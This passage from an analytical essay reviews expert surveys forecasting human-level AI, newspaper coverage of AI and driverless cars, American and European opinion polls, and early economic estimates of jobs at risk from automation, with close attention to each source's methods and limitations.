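Müller and Bostrom began their own survey in November 2012, 21 months after the broadcast. To avoid favoring any one camp, they did not use the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "human-level". They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people they invited, 170 (31%) replied.

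They approached four groups. One had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Dreyfus gave a keynote. Another had attended two conferences on general AI in Oxford in December 2012. The others were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Respondents also assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last two columns give the average probability for the two good outcomes and the two bad ones.

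| Group | Replies | Median 50% date | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 41% | 35% |
| General AI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 53% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 61% | 19% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 60% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 52% | 31% |

The general AI conferences, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies, strongly influenced the overall median date of 2040. The most cited authors, whose median was 2050, are a better guide to mainstream opinion, but only 29 of them answered. Müller and Bostrom also excluded from the medians anyone who ticked "never", which was seven people (4%) for the 50% date and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% date, so the published dates are slightly too early as a summary of everyone's views.

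People at the general AI conferences also gave existential catastrophe a higher average probability (24%) than the most cited authors did (8%). One of the two Oxford conferences was about the risks of general AI, so it had probably drawn people who already worried about them. The paper gives an overall figure of 18%. The survey's results page on the PT-AI website gives 19%, but the five percentages there add up to 110%, so the paper is the safer source.

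Dreyfus refused to take part, calling the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". If others who thought the whole idea confused also stayed away, the survey's dates would be too early. To test this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen people who had not replied, but only three answered. Their dates were mostly earlier than their groups' averages, which is mildly reassuring, but three people are too few to settle the question.

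Respondents could also choose any number of research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Neural networks had 40%, large datasets 36%, and robotics 4%, second from the bottom of 17 options. If Google's cars had persuaded many respondents that general AI was coming, more of them might have picked robotics. This is weak evidence, because 35% chose "embodied systems", which could include a car, and nobody would have classed Watson under robotics.

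### The surveys since 2016

Later surveys polled a more clearly defined population, researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the report on the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, which suggests how much wider interest had become since the Oxford poll.

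All four surveys defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider whether this was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. This bar is far higher than Müller and Bostrom's, because a single task that people still do better or more cheaply would delay HLMI. The 2016 survey, conducted in the weeks after AlphaGo's victory, drew 352 responses, 21% of the people invited. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061.

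That date is also a different statistic from the earlier medians. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*), from a family called the gamma distribution, to each person's three points, and then averaged the curves of all *N* people:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) ∑ *F*ᵢ(*t*).

The 50% date is the year *t* at which *F*(*t*) reaches one half. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the belief that HLMI may never come.

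Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe a similar survey from late 2019. They wrote to 2,652 authors, received 524 responses (about 20%) and used 296 for their forecasts. Their definition was looser than Grace's, requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They combined the respondents' forecast curves by taking the median of each of the curves' two parameters, which gave a date of 2060. Applying this method to the 2016 answers moved that survey's date from 2061 to 2058, so a shift of two or three years can come from the arithmetic alone.

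They also went back to the 352 people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers, apparently the first time anyone had put an AI forecasting question to the same respondents twice. On the original question, the 49 moved their combined forecast from 2062 to 2076. A later date is surprising after three years of rapid progress, but with so few people the change could easily be chance.

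In 2022 Grace's team received 738 responses, a rate of 17%, and the 50% date was 2060, almost the same as in 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 people responded (15%), and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a 50% date of 2047, 13 years earlier, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The team had also widened the sample from two publication venues to six, but authors from the new venues gave similar answers, so the wider sample does not explain the shift.

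The dates in the same survey depended heavily on how the question was asked. The team asked half of the respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability by a given year. One half put an even chance 17 years away, and the other put it 34 years away. The team also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2116, although the two events ought to be nearly the same. The 2047 date is therefore not a precise measure of what researchers believe, but its fall of 13 years in one year is still good evidence of a real change, because the mix of question formats stayed the same.

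The newest survey in the series dates from December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, Grace's group invited 19,874 researchers and 2,052 (10%) replied. Removing people the group had invited by mistake left 1,580. The 50% date was 2042, and the date for automating every occupation was 2098. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the names.

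### Forecasts in 2026

More recent forecasts come from smaller or differently chosen groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel surveyed in April and May 2026. It defines general AI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 2047.

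Surprisingly, this is later than the 2042 forecast from December 2024, although it came after more than a year of fast progress and the definition leaves out physical work. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and its date depends on when a majority will agree, which may lag behind the technology. By contrast, in an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 22% thought general AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and only 4% thought it could never be built, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The definition required only performance at the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The sample is too small to carry much weight, but such answers would have been very surprising at the Dartmouth conference in 2006.

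The boldest published forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), released on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, six forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

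Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. This bears directly on how soon AI could take over AI research, so it deserves more weight than a general impression of progress. But it concerns one company and is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had moved it earlier again. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes these risks very seriously, disagrees with the latest date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written as thezvi, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

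Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters slower still. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that general AI might well come by 2030, and forecasters who do well over 18 months may not do well over 20 years.

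### Why the series cannot isolate 2010 and 2011

Side by side, the surveys look like this:

| Asked | Answers | Response rate | What machines must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, Dartmouth | 123 | unknown | simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 81% said over 50 years or never |
| 2009, AGI-09 | 21 | unknown | pass the Turing test | 2040 |
| January 2011, Oxford | 35 | 41% | replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
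| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | 20% | do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | as in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | as in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | as in 2016 | 2042 |

These surveys don't show whether Watson affected researchers' forecasts, because both the respondents and the question changed with every survey up to 2016. The forecast date moved ten years earlier between January 2011 and 2012–13, but the later definition was easier to meet, and almost half of the later answers came from conferences on general AI. The 2016 date of 2061 isn't evidence that Watson had no effect, since that survey used the hardest definition of all.

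Nobody asked the same people the same question before October 2010 and again after February 2011. Some of the Oxford respondents had also been at AGI-09, but nobody matched their answers, and both polls came before the Watson broadcast. A before-and-after study could have followed the method Zhang and colleagues used with 49 researchers, but it would have needed a larger panel, because even a 14-year shift in those researchers' forecasts could have been chance. A larger panel would still have had trouble separating the effects of Watson and the cars from those of the rise of deep learning in the same years.

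The closest available comparison is between two audiences from the same conference series, surveyed in March 2009 and December 2012. The 2009 audience gave 2040 for the Turing test, and the 2012 audience gave the same year for HLMI, which Müller and Bostrom say very likely implies the ability to pass a Turing test. The date therefore showed no obvious change after Google's announcement and Watson's win, which both fell between the two conferences. However, people who already believed in general AI had the least to learn from the two machines, and with only 21 answers from 2009, a shift of several years could go undetected.

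In 2009, some specialists were already forecasting general AI for around the middle of the century, and the Oxford group gave similar dates while still unsure whether Watson would win. Watson and driverless cars therefore did not first persuade specialists to take general AI seriously, though they may have had a smaller effect on researchers who attended none of these conferences.

The only large shift in researchers' forecasts that anyone has measured by repeating the same question came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. Grace and colleagues cannot prove that ChatGPT caused it, but researchers could try ChatGPT for themselves, and few had been able to try Watson or Google's cars.

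## What newspapers wrote and what the public told pollsters

Newspaper archives cover the whole period, whereas nobody asked the same researchers the same question before and after the two demonstrations. Researchers can use the archives to track how often journalists wrote about AI, in what tone, and with which hopes and fears. Polls measure public opinion more directly, but pollsters hardly asked about driverless cars or AI until both demonstrations were over.

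### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million articles that the Times had published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016. They kept only paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000. Single sentences would have been too short, because a reader often needs the previous sentence to know that "its" refers to AI.

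Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read each paragraph for 15 cents apiece. They rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, each on a five-point scale. They also ticked any hopes or concerns that applied from a list that included better healthcare and loss of control.

The three readers often disagreed about these themes, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many votes a paragraph needed to count. They read every paragraph that at least one reader had marked for one theme, military uses of AI, and found that 81% expressed the concern. Requiring two votes removed all the false positives but missed 41% of the genuine cases, and requiring three missed 82%. Many themes were rare, so they settled on one vote.

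Fast and Horvitz estimated the recall of this one-vote rule, the share of genuine cases it catches, at 1.00. They searched for genuine cases only among paragraphs that somebody had already ticked, so the rule could not miss any, and they acknowledge that its true recall is lower. They also ran the check only on military uses, which readers may find easier to spot than worries about loss of control.

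The overall tone hardly changed. In most years optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds became more numerous after 2009. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, wrongly describes the study as showing a move from optimistic to more critical coverage. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) accurately summarizes the tone as consistently optimistic.

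The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Fears about jobs and about machines without morals also rose, while the hope that AI would make work easier became less common. Complaints that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988, and many recent ones refer to past disappointments.

The rise is believable, but its size is uncertain because the tripling is based on few cases. Raters found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. If they were as accurate here as on military uses, about 45 of the 231 were false alarms. The Times ran few AI articles in the 1980s, so two or three more mentions then would have made the rise look much smaller.

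Fast and Horvitz checked the trend against Reddit, a large discussion site. They trained a program on the rated Times paragraphs to recognise worry about loss of control, then ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that contained "artificial intelligence". The program correctly classified about 80% of a sample of 100 posts. Worry on Reddit grew much as it had in the Times, so the trend is less likely to have come only from the choices of one newspaper's editors. But the posts begin in 2010, so they show almost nothing about opinion before Google's announcement, and Reddit users were reading the same news.

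### Driverless vehicles as a keyword

The Times labels its articles with subject keywords. For each five-year period, Fast and Horvitz looked for the keywords most closely tied to articles about AI, using a quantity called mutual information:

*I* = ∑ P(*k*, *a*) log [ P(*k*, *a*) / (P(*k*) P(*a*)) ].

Here *k* records whether an article has the keyword, *a* records whether it mentions AI, and the sum covers all four combinations. If the two were unrelated, every fraction would equal 1, so every logarithm would be zero and *I* would be zero too. The more a keyword helps in guessing whether an article mentions AI, the larger *I* is.

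"Space weapons" was among the keywords for the late 1980s and "chess" for the late 1990s, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. For 2010–15 the published selection includes "driverless vehicles", along with "computer vision", "start-ups" and "doomsday". A keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify, so its place on the list shows that it was closely associated with AI, but not that it appeared in many stories. Still, journalists writing about AI in these years were clearly also writing about driverless cars.

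That selection leaves out many keywords, but nothing in it refers to Watson or quiz shows. Fast and Horvitz do quote a 2013 passage that mentions Watson, about a Cleveland Clinic project to help doctors make diagnoses, as an example of hope for healthcare. Their example of fear about loss of control is Markoff's article on the AAAI panel, which the Times printed more than a year before Google announced its cars.

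### When the coverage grew

The rise that Fast and Horvitz found began in late 2009, before either demonstration, but a further jump in 2011 would still be evidence that Watson had an effect.

The best year-by-year counts come from Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, who found 2,485 articles mentioning "artificial intelligence" in five large American dailies between January 2009 and September 2018. They read a sample of 399, drawn in proportion to each year's total. Their breakdown by topic reveals how many sampled articles came from each year, and multiplying by 2,485 / 399, or about 6.2, gives a rough total for all five papers:

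| Year | Articles in the sample | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 | 25 |
| 2010 | 6 | 35 |
| 2011 | 6 | 35 |
| 2012 | 9 | 55 |
| 2013 | 8 | 50 |
| 2014 | 10 | 60 |
| 2015 | 24 | 150 |
| 2016 | 67 | 415 |
| 2017 | 123 | 765 |
| 2018, to mid-September | 142 | 885 |

Coverage of AI was flat between 2010 and 2011, the year of the quiz match. Each sampled article stands for about six published ones, so the sample could miss a small rise. It could also miss articles that called Watson a computer without using the words "artificial intelligence". But coverage in 2011 was nowhere near the level of 2015 and 2016, when five of the country's biggest newspapers together printed more AI articles in a month than they had in most of 2011.

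These figures are more consistent with those of Fast and Horvitz than they seem. Coverage more than doubled between 2009 and 2014, but it started near zero, so AI was still a small subject until 2015. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, found a similar pattern in the Times, The Guardian and the technology publications Wired and Gizmodo, where the number of AI articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015 and peaked in 2018. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 studies and reports that most of those covering a long period put the sharp increase around 2015. The usual explanations are the success of deep learning and the spread of AI into everyday products, healthcare and cars.

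Nguyen and Hekman also used a program to sort their 3,098 articles into 14 groups by vocabulary, and two human readers agreed with it on 90% of a sample. Driverless vehicles formed the smallest group, with 77 articles (2.5%), compared with 564 on AI research and 691 on robots in culture. Each article went into only one group, so the count misses, for example, an article on jobs that mentions driverless trucks in passing. It also leaves out reports on driverless cars that never use the term AI. Even so, driverless cars were a small part of these publications' AI coverage.

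### From driverless cars to fears of superior machines

Journalists could still use the cars to introduce much larger fears. *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, a column that Scientific American printed in October 2015 as *Robots Rising*, says that real robots had been a disappointment for decades but that something had shifted in the previous three years. Its first piece of evidence is that driverless cars had logged nearly two million miles on public roads, followed by drones that avoid obstacles and two-legged walking robots. The next paragraph turns to warnings from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk about increasingly smart machines.

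The column gives no argument for moving from one to the other. It says the three men were responding to an initiative of the physicist Max Tegmark, and the worry it attributes to him concerns software that rewrites itself, which no driverless car did. Tegmark does use a car as an illustration. He imagines ordering a "super-AI car" to reach the airport as fast as possible and arriving chased by helicopters and covered in vomit, to show that a machine can follow an instruction exactly and still do something nobody wanted. A car makes the point easy to picture, but the argument would work as well with any other powerful machine.

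### Who set the tone

Newspapers often relied on sources with a commercial interest in AI. Chuan and colleagues found that 65% of the sampled articles cited someone from a company, while 29% cited a scientist. Slightly more articles mentioned a benefit (53%) than a risk (48%). Reporters were quite specific about job losses, privacy and misuse, but vague about threats to human existence and technology running out of control, so readers would seldom have learned how that loss of control was supposed to happen.

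The same pattern appears in reporting on medicine, the field in which IBM tried to sell Watson. In *The AI doctor will see you now*, Bunz and Braghieri (2022) studied 365 articles from 1980 to 2019 about AI systems that take over work from doctors and nurses. The articles tended to present the machines as better than the human experts. Watson for Oncology would not have matched that description, because it mostly repeated the preferences of doctors at one hospital.

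Journalists did not simply repeat company claims, though. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek et al., 2026) examined 208 articles published in three leading American dailies in the year before generative AI took off. The articles were mostly cautious and dealt more with present uses than with speculation about the future. Their tone was more positive when a tool's developers or vendors were the only people discussing it.

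Sanguinetti cites two studies that found about six times as many AI articles in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as in the six months before. No study has measured anything similar around February 2011. ChatGPT's effect on tone was less uniform. Researchers describe early British coverage of ChatGPT as sensational and Spanish coverage as distrustful, whereas *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* reports a shift from concern to optimism.

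Press coverage of AI differs between countries, so it is risky to generalise from American newspapers. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, found that between 2020 and 2022 Swiss, German, British and American papers wrote mostly about progress and economic effects, usually favourably, and much less about ethics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that media in six countries rank the risks of AI differently. In the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets also stress different risks. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers presented AI as inevitable, with an uncertain outcome, and often compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change.

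The most careful comparison of regions is *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026). It covers 8,924 English-language articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024, plus 4,000 articles on other subjects from the same outlets. Piper and Pearman used two language models to identify the moral of each story. North American articles were the most likely to have a cautionary moral, by about 15 percentage points.

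However, North American news is gloomier about most things. An AI story there had a 33% chance of being negative in tone, compared with 41% for other stories. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in caution shrank from 15 points to 5. This adjustment may go too far, since a negative tone in an article about AI can itself express worry about AI. But the comparison with other subjects doesn't have that problem, and it supports their main conclusion that much of the caution is a habit of North American journalism.

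### Would people ride in a driverless car?

American pollsters began asking about driverless cars a few years after Google's announcement. According to Pew Research Center's *From teleportation to robot servants* (2014), 48% of Americans said they would like to ride in one and 50% said they would not. The sample was 1,001 adults, interviewed by telephone in February of that year (Latin Post, *Pew Study Finds Americans Wary of Future Technology*, 2014).

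In 2017 the centre asked 4,135 adults whether they would want to ride in a driverless vehicle if they had the chance. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ attitudes toward driverless vehicles* reports that 44% said yes and 56% no. Whether that was a real fall from 48% depends partly on sampling error. For two random samples of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, chance alone produces a larger gap than

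1.96 √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

only about one time in twenty. Here the limit is 3.4 points, so a drop of four is barely beyond it. The centre had also switched from telephone interviews to an online panel, which can change answers by itself.

By November 2021, only 37% of respondents said they would want to ride in a driverless car, and 63% said they would not. Pew Research Center warns that these figures are not directly comparable with those of 2017 because the wording changed. The fall is large enough that the wording probably does not explain all of it, but nobody can say how much it does explain.

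The motoring association AAA has asked American drivers a different question, whether they would be afraid to ride in a driverless car. It has asked more often, with samples of roughly a thousand people or more:

| Survey | Would not want to ride (all adults) | Afraid to ride (drivers, AAA) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 50% | |
| 2016 | | 75% |
| Early 2017 | | 78% |
| Mid-2017 | 56% | |
| Late 2017 | | 63% |
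| Spring 2018 | | 73% |
| 2019 | | 71% |
| 2021 | 63% | 54% |
| 2022 | | 55% |
| 2023 | | 68% |
| 2024 | | 66% |
| 2025 | | 61% |

In 2021 more people said they would refuse a ride than told AAA they were afraid, partly because fear and unwillingness are different and partly because AAA let drivers answer that they were unsure, as 32% did. The rise in fear from 63% to 73% between late 2017 and spring 2018 is the easiest to explain, because the surveys were only months apart and one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in between.

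Each of the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys covers about 27,000 people, interviewed in their homes. In both 2014 and 2017, most respondents said they would be uncomfortable being driven in a driverless car. As these cars became famous, the share of respondents with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014 and 61% in 2017, when the question also mentioned artificial intelligence.

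Of the Americans who told pollsters in 2017 that they did not want to ride in a driverless car, 42% said they did not trust the technology or would not hand a life-or-death decision to a machine, and another 30% cited safety. A 25-year-old woman wanted to be in control and "not have the machine choose what's best for me". This worry about giving up control of a car resembles the fear of losing control of powerful AI systems, but a person can easily have one without the other.

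The public was also more cautious than company press releases might suggest. In 2017, when carmakers were promising driverless models by 2020 or 2021, only 9% of Americans expected most vehicles on the road to be driverless within ten years. More than half expected it to take between 10 and 49 years, and 8% said it would never happen. The companies were forecasting when the first cars would go on sale, a much easier target than replacing most vehicles, but the public's caution has held up well.

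### Fear and hope about AI itself

Pollsters asked about AI only occasionally at first. Fast and Horvitz mention a poll that the British Science Association published in 2015, in which one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity, and another by the American television programme 60 Minutes in 2016. They write that such polls show more optimism than pessimism, and growing fear for human existence and jobs. The polls can support the first claim, but a question asked only once cannot show that fear was growing.

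A regular American series began in 2021. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of a question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both:

| Survey | More excited | More concerned | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
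| July–August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |

The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Later versions said only "artificial intelligence (AI)". The wording changed before the jump between 2022 and 2023 and therefore cannot have caused it. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the movements since 2023 are too small to interpret.

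Concern about work has kept rising even though general concern has levelled off. In August 2024, 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, and by June 2026, 71% did. Pew Research Center's account of the 2026 survey notes that young adults have also grown more concerned.

None of these questions is about general AI. A person who dislikes automated customer service and a person who fears superintelligence would both tick "more concerned". Respondents also have different ideas of AI. Nguyen and Hekman cite a British survey in which almost half the respondents had a fairly accurate idea of what AI is, while many had distorted views of its effects.

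### Whether the two attitudes moved together

Surveys that asked the same people about both subjects give the strongest comparison. In 2017, 54% of Americans were worried about driverless vehicles and 40% were enthusiastic. In the same survey, 72% were worried about a future in which robots and computers do many human jobs and 33% were enthusiastic, according to PYMNTS's *Pew Says Consumers Not Ready For Robots Or Self-Driving Cars*. The Day's *Opinions toward driverless vehicles split in Pew survey* reports that robots that care for the elderly divided people almost evenly, with 47% worried and 44% enthusiastic. People judged each use separately, and driverless cars worried them less than the wider prospect of machines replacing workers.

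Over time, fear of driverless cars and concern about AI diverged. In AAA's surveys, fear of the cars rose 13 points between early 2022 and early 2023, while general concern about AI hardly changed between November 2021 and December 2022. Concern about AI then rose 14 points in the next eight months. After that, fear of the cars fell from 68% to 61% by 2025, while concern about AI stayed at about half the population. Waymo's taxis were carrying far more passengers by then, which may have reassured some drivers, though no poll has tested this. If people had seen the cars mainly as a sign of where AI was heading, the two figures should have stayed closer together.

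Public opinion also differed from newspaper coverage. Optimistic articles in the Times outnumbered pessimistic ones for thirty years, but in 2021 twice as many Americans were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports on a study by the media monitoring company Carma, which covered 12,000 articles from 2025 and 6,300 people in 19 markets. Carma rated 57% of the coverage as positive and found that the media overstated public excitement in most of those markets. Carma sells media analysis, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. But its finding fits the American figures, and it weakens Fast and Horvitz's use of a newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion.

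### What polls cannot say about causes

The earliest polls cited here are from 2012, after Google's announcement and Watson's match, so they can't show how the demonstrations changed public opinion. Pollsters also asked about cars and AI rather than the events themselves, so the polls don't show how many people changed their minds because of Watson.

In 2017, Americans who had heard more about driverless cars were more willing to ride in one. Of those who had heard a lot, 57% said they would, compared with 38% of those who had heard a little and 23% of those who had heard nothing. News may have persuaded people, but those who like new technology also read more about it, and the well informed included more men and more college graduates, who were keener on the cars anyway. Sanguinetti found that few studies connect coverage of AI with public perception, though many researchers call for such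 studies.

Even a large effect can take time to appear in a poll. The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and concern was only one point higher than a year earlier. The big change came over the following months, as people used the program and read about it. A poll in the week after Watson's win might likewise have missed a slow effect. By the time regular surveys began, however, that effect would have been mixed with the effects of everything else that had happened in AI since 2011.

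## Estimates of jobs at risk, and what happened to those jobs

Most Americans polled in 2017 worried that machines would do many human jobs. Economists had reopened the subject a few years earlier. Google's cars and Watson mattered more to their argument than to most other arguments, because economists had published lists of tasks they thought computers could not take over, with driving in traffic as a standard example.

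### Why economists thought driving was safe

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out the usual view in 2003. They divided work into manual and cognitive tasks, and each of those into routine and non-routine ones. A routine task follows rules that a programmer can write down in full, as in bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. It can still be hard for a person, as adding up ten thousand numbers is. One of their examples of a non-routine task was "navigating a car through city traffic", which most adults find easy. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) later quoted that line to show how fast the field had moved.

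Levy and Murnane repeated the point in their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*. They wrote that a left turn against oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows. No vehicle finished that year's desert race, which seemed to support their view. Their theory also fitted the job figures. Since the 1980s, employment had grown in well-paid professional work and in low-paid services such as cleaning and care, while the routine office and factory jobs in between had shrunk.

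### The car and the quiz as counter-evidence

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disputed this view in their 2011 book *Race Against the Machine*. In the excerpt printed with WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?*, they compare the 2004 book with Google's announcement of October 2010. They wrote that within six years, driving had gone from an example of what computers could not do to an example of what they could.

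They treated Levy and Murnane's other main example, complex communication, in the same way. Their evidence was Watson, which had to work out the meaning of punning clues, and GeoFluent, a program that translated customers' online chat messages. In one company's trial, about 90% of the customers and employees found GeoFluent useful.

To explain why these successes had come together, they borrowed a story from Ray Kurzweil. An inventor asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, the yield of a large field. The second half of the board ruins him. Brynjolfsson and McAfee started the clock in 1958, when American statisticians began to count information technology as a category of investment, and assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months:

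1958 + 32 × 1.5 = 2006.

By this calculation, the driverless car and Watson were early products of the second half of the chessboard. The date depends heavily on the assumptions, since doubling every two years would give 2022. The calculation also does not show how many doublings a given task needs. It illustrates that steady doubling eventually produces surprises, but it is not evidence that driving or conversation had been solved.

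Their direct reply to Levy and Murnane is stronger, though overstated. They wrote that the challenge of driving on populated roads "has largely been met" when Google's cars had covered little more than 1,000 miles without a person intervening. Levy and Murnane were partly right, because nobody wrote down the rules a human driver follows. Google's engineers relied instead on recorded maps and software that learned from examples.

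*Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, an article for managers adapted from the book and published in MIT Sloan Management Review, described new applications as able to do "anything from answering game show questions to driving cars". No single application did both, so the phrase makes two narrow systems sound like one system with broad ability.

Even so, this is the clearest case of writers citing the two demonstrations, soon after they happened, as their reason for rejecting an established view. People also listened because unemployment had stayed high since the 2008 financial crisis. Frey and Osborne themselves say that weak labour markets had sharpened the debate about technology and jobs.

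### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, tried to estimate how many jobs were at risk. They accepted Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument that computers had moved beyond routine tasks, and proposed that a computer could take over almost any task for which engineers had enough data.

"The Future of Employment" used Google's maps and Watson as two of its main examples. It argued that a car could now carry a representation of the whole road network, which made navigation far simpler. It also described cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering using Watson to compare each patient with 1.5 million records and trials and find the treatment most likely to succeed. That description was wrong, because the software mostly repeated the preferences of the hospital's own doctors.

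Their economic model has one equation:

*Q* = (*L*ₛ + *C*)^(1−β) × *L*ₙ^β.

*Q* is output, *L*ₛ is labour in tasks that computers can do, *C* is computer capital and *L*ₙ is labour in tasks that computers cannot do. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how much *L*ₙ matters. Because *L*ₛ and *C* are added together, computers can replace workers one for one in the tasks computers can do, and wages for those tasks fall as computers get cheaper. *L*ₙ is multiplied by the rest, so cheaper computers make that labour more valuable, and workers move towards it.

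Frey and Osborne still had to decide which jobs belong in *L*ₙ. They identified three abilities that engineers could not yet reproduce, which they called bottlenecks: perception and manipulation in untidy surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They then estimated how much each occupation depends on these abilities.

They began by labelling 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. The group read each job's description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, provided that enough data existed. A job got a 1 if so and a 0 if not. They chose only jobs about which they felt confident, and gave 37 of them a 1. (The paper's acknowledgements thank Bostrom, Sandberg and Müller, who were surveying opinion on general AI in the same years.)

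Next they described every occupation by nine numbers from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that rates jobs on hundreds of characteristics. Three concern perception and manipulation, such as finger dexterity, two concern creativity, and four concern social skills such as negotiation.

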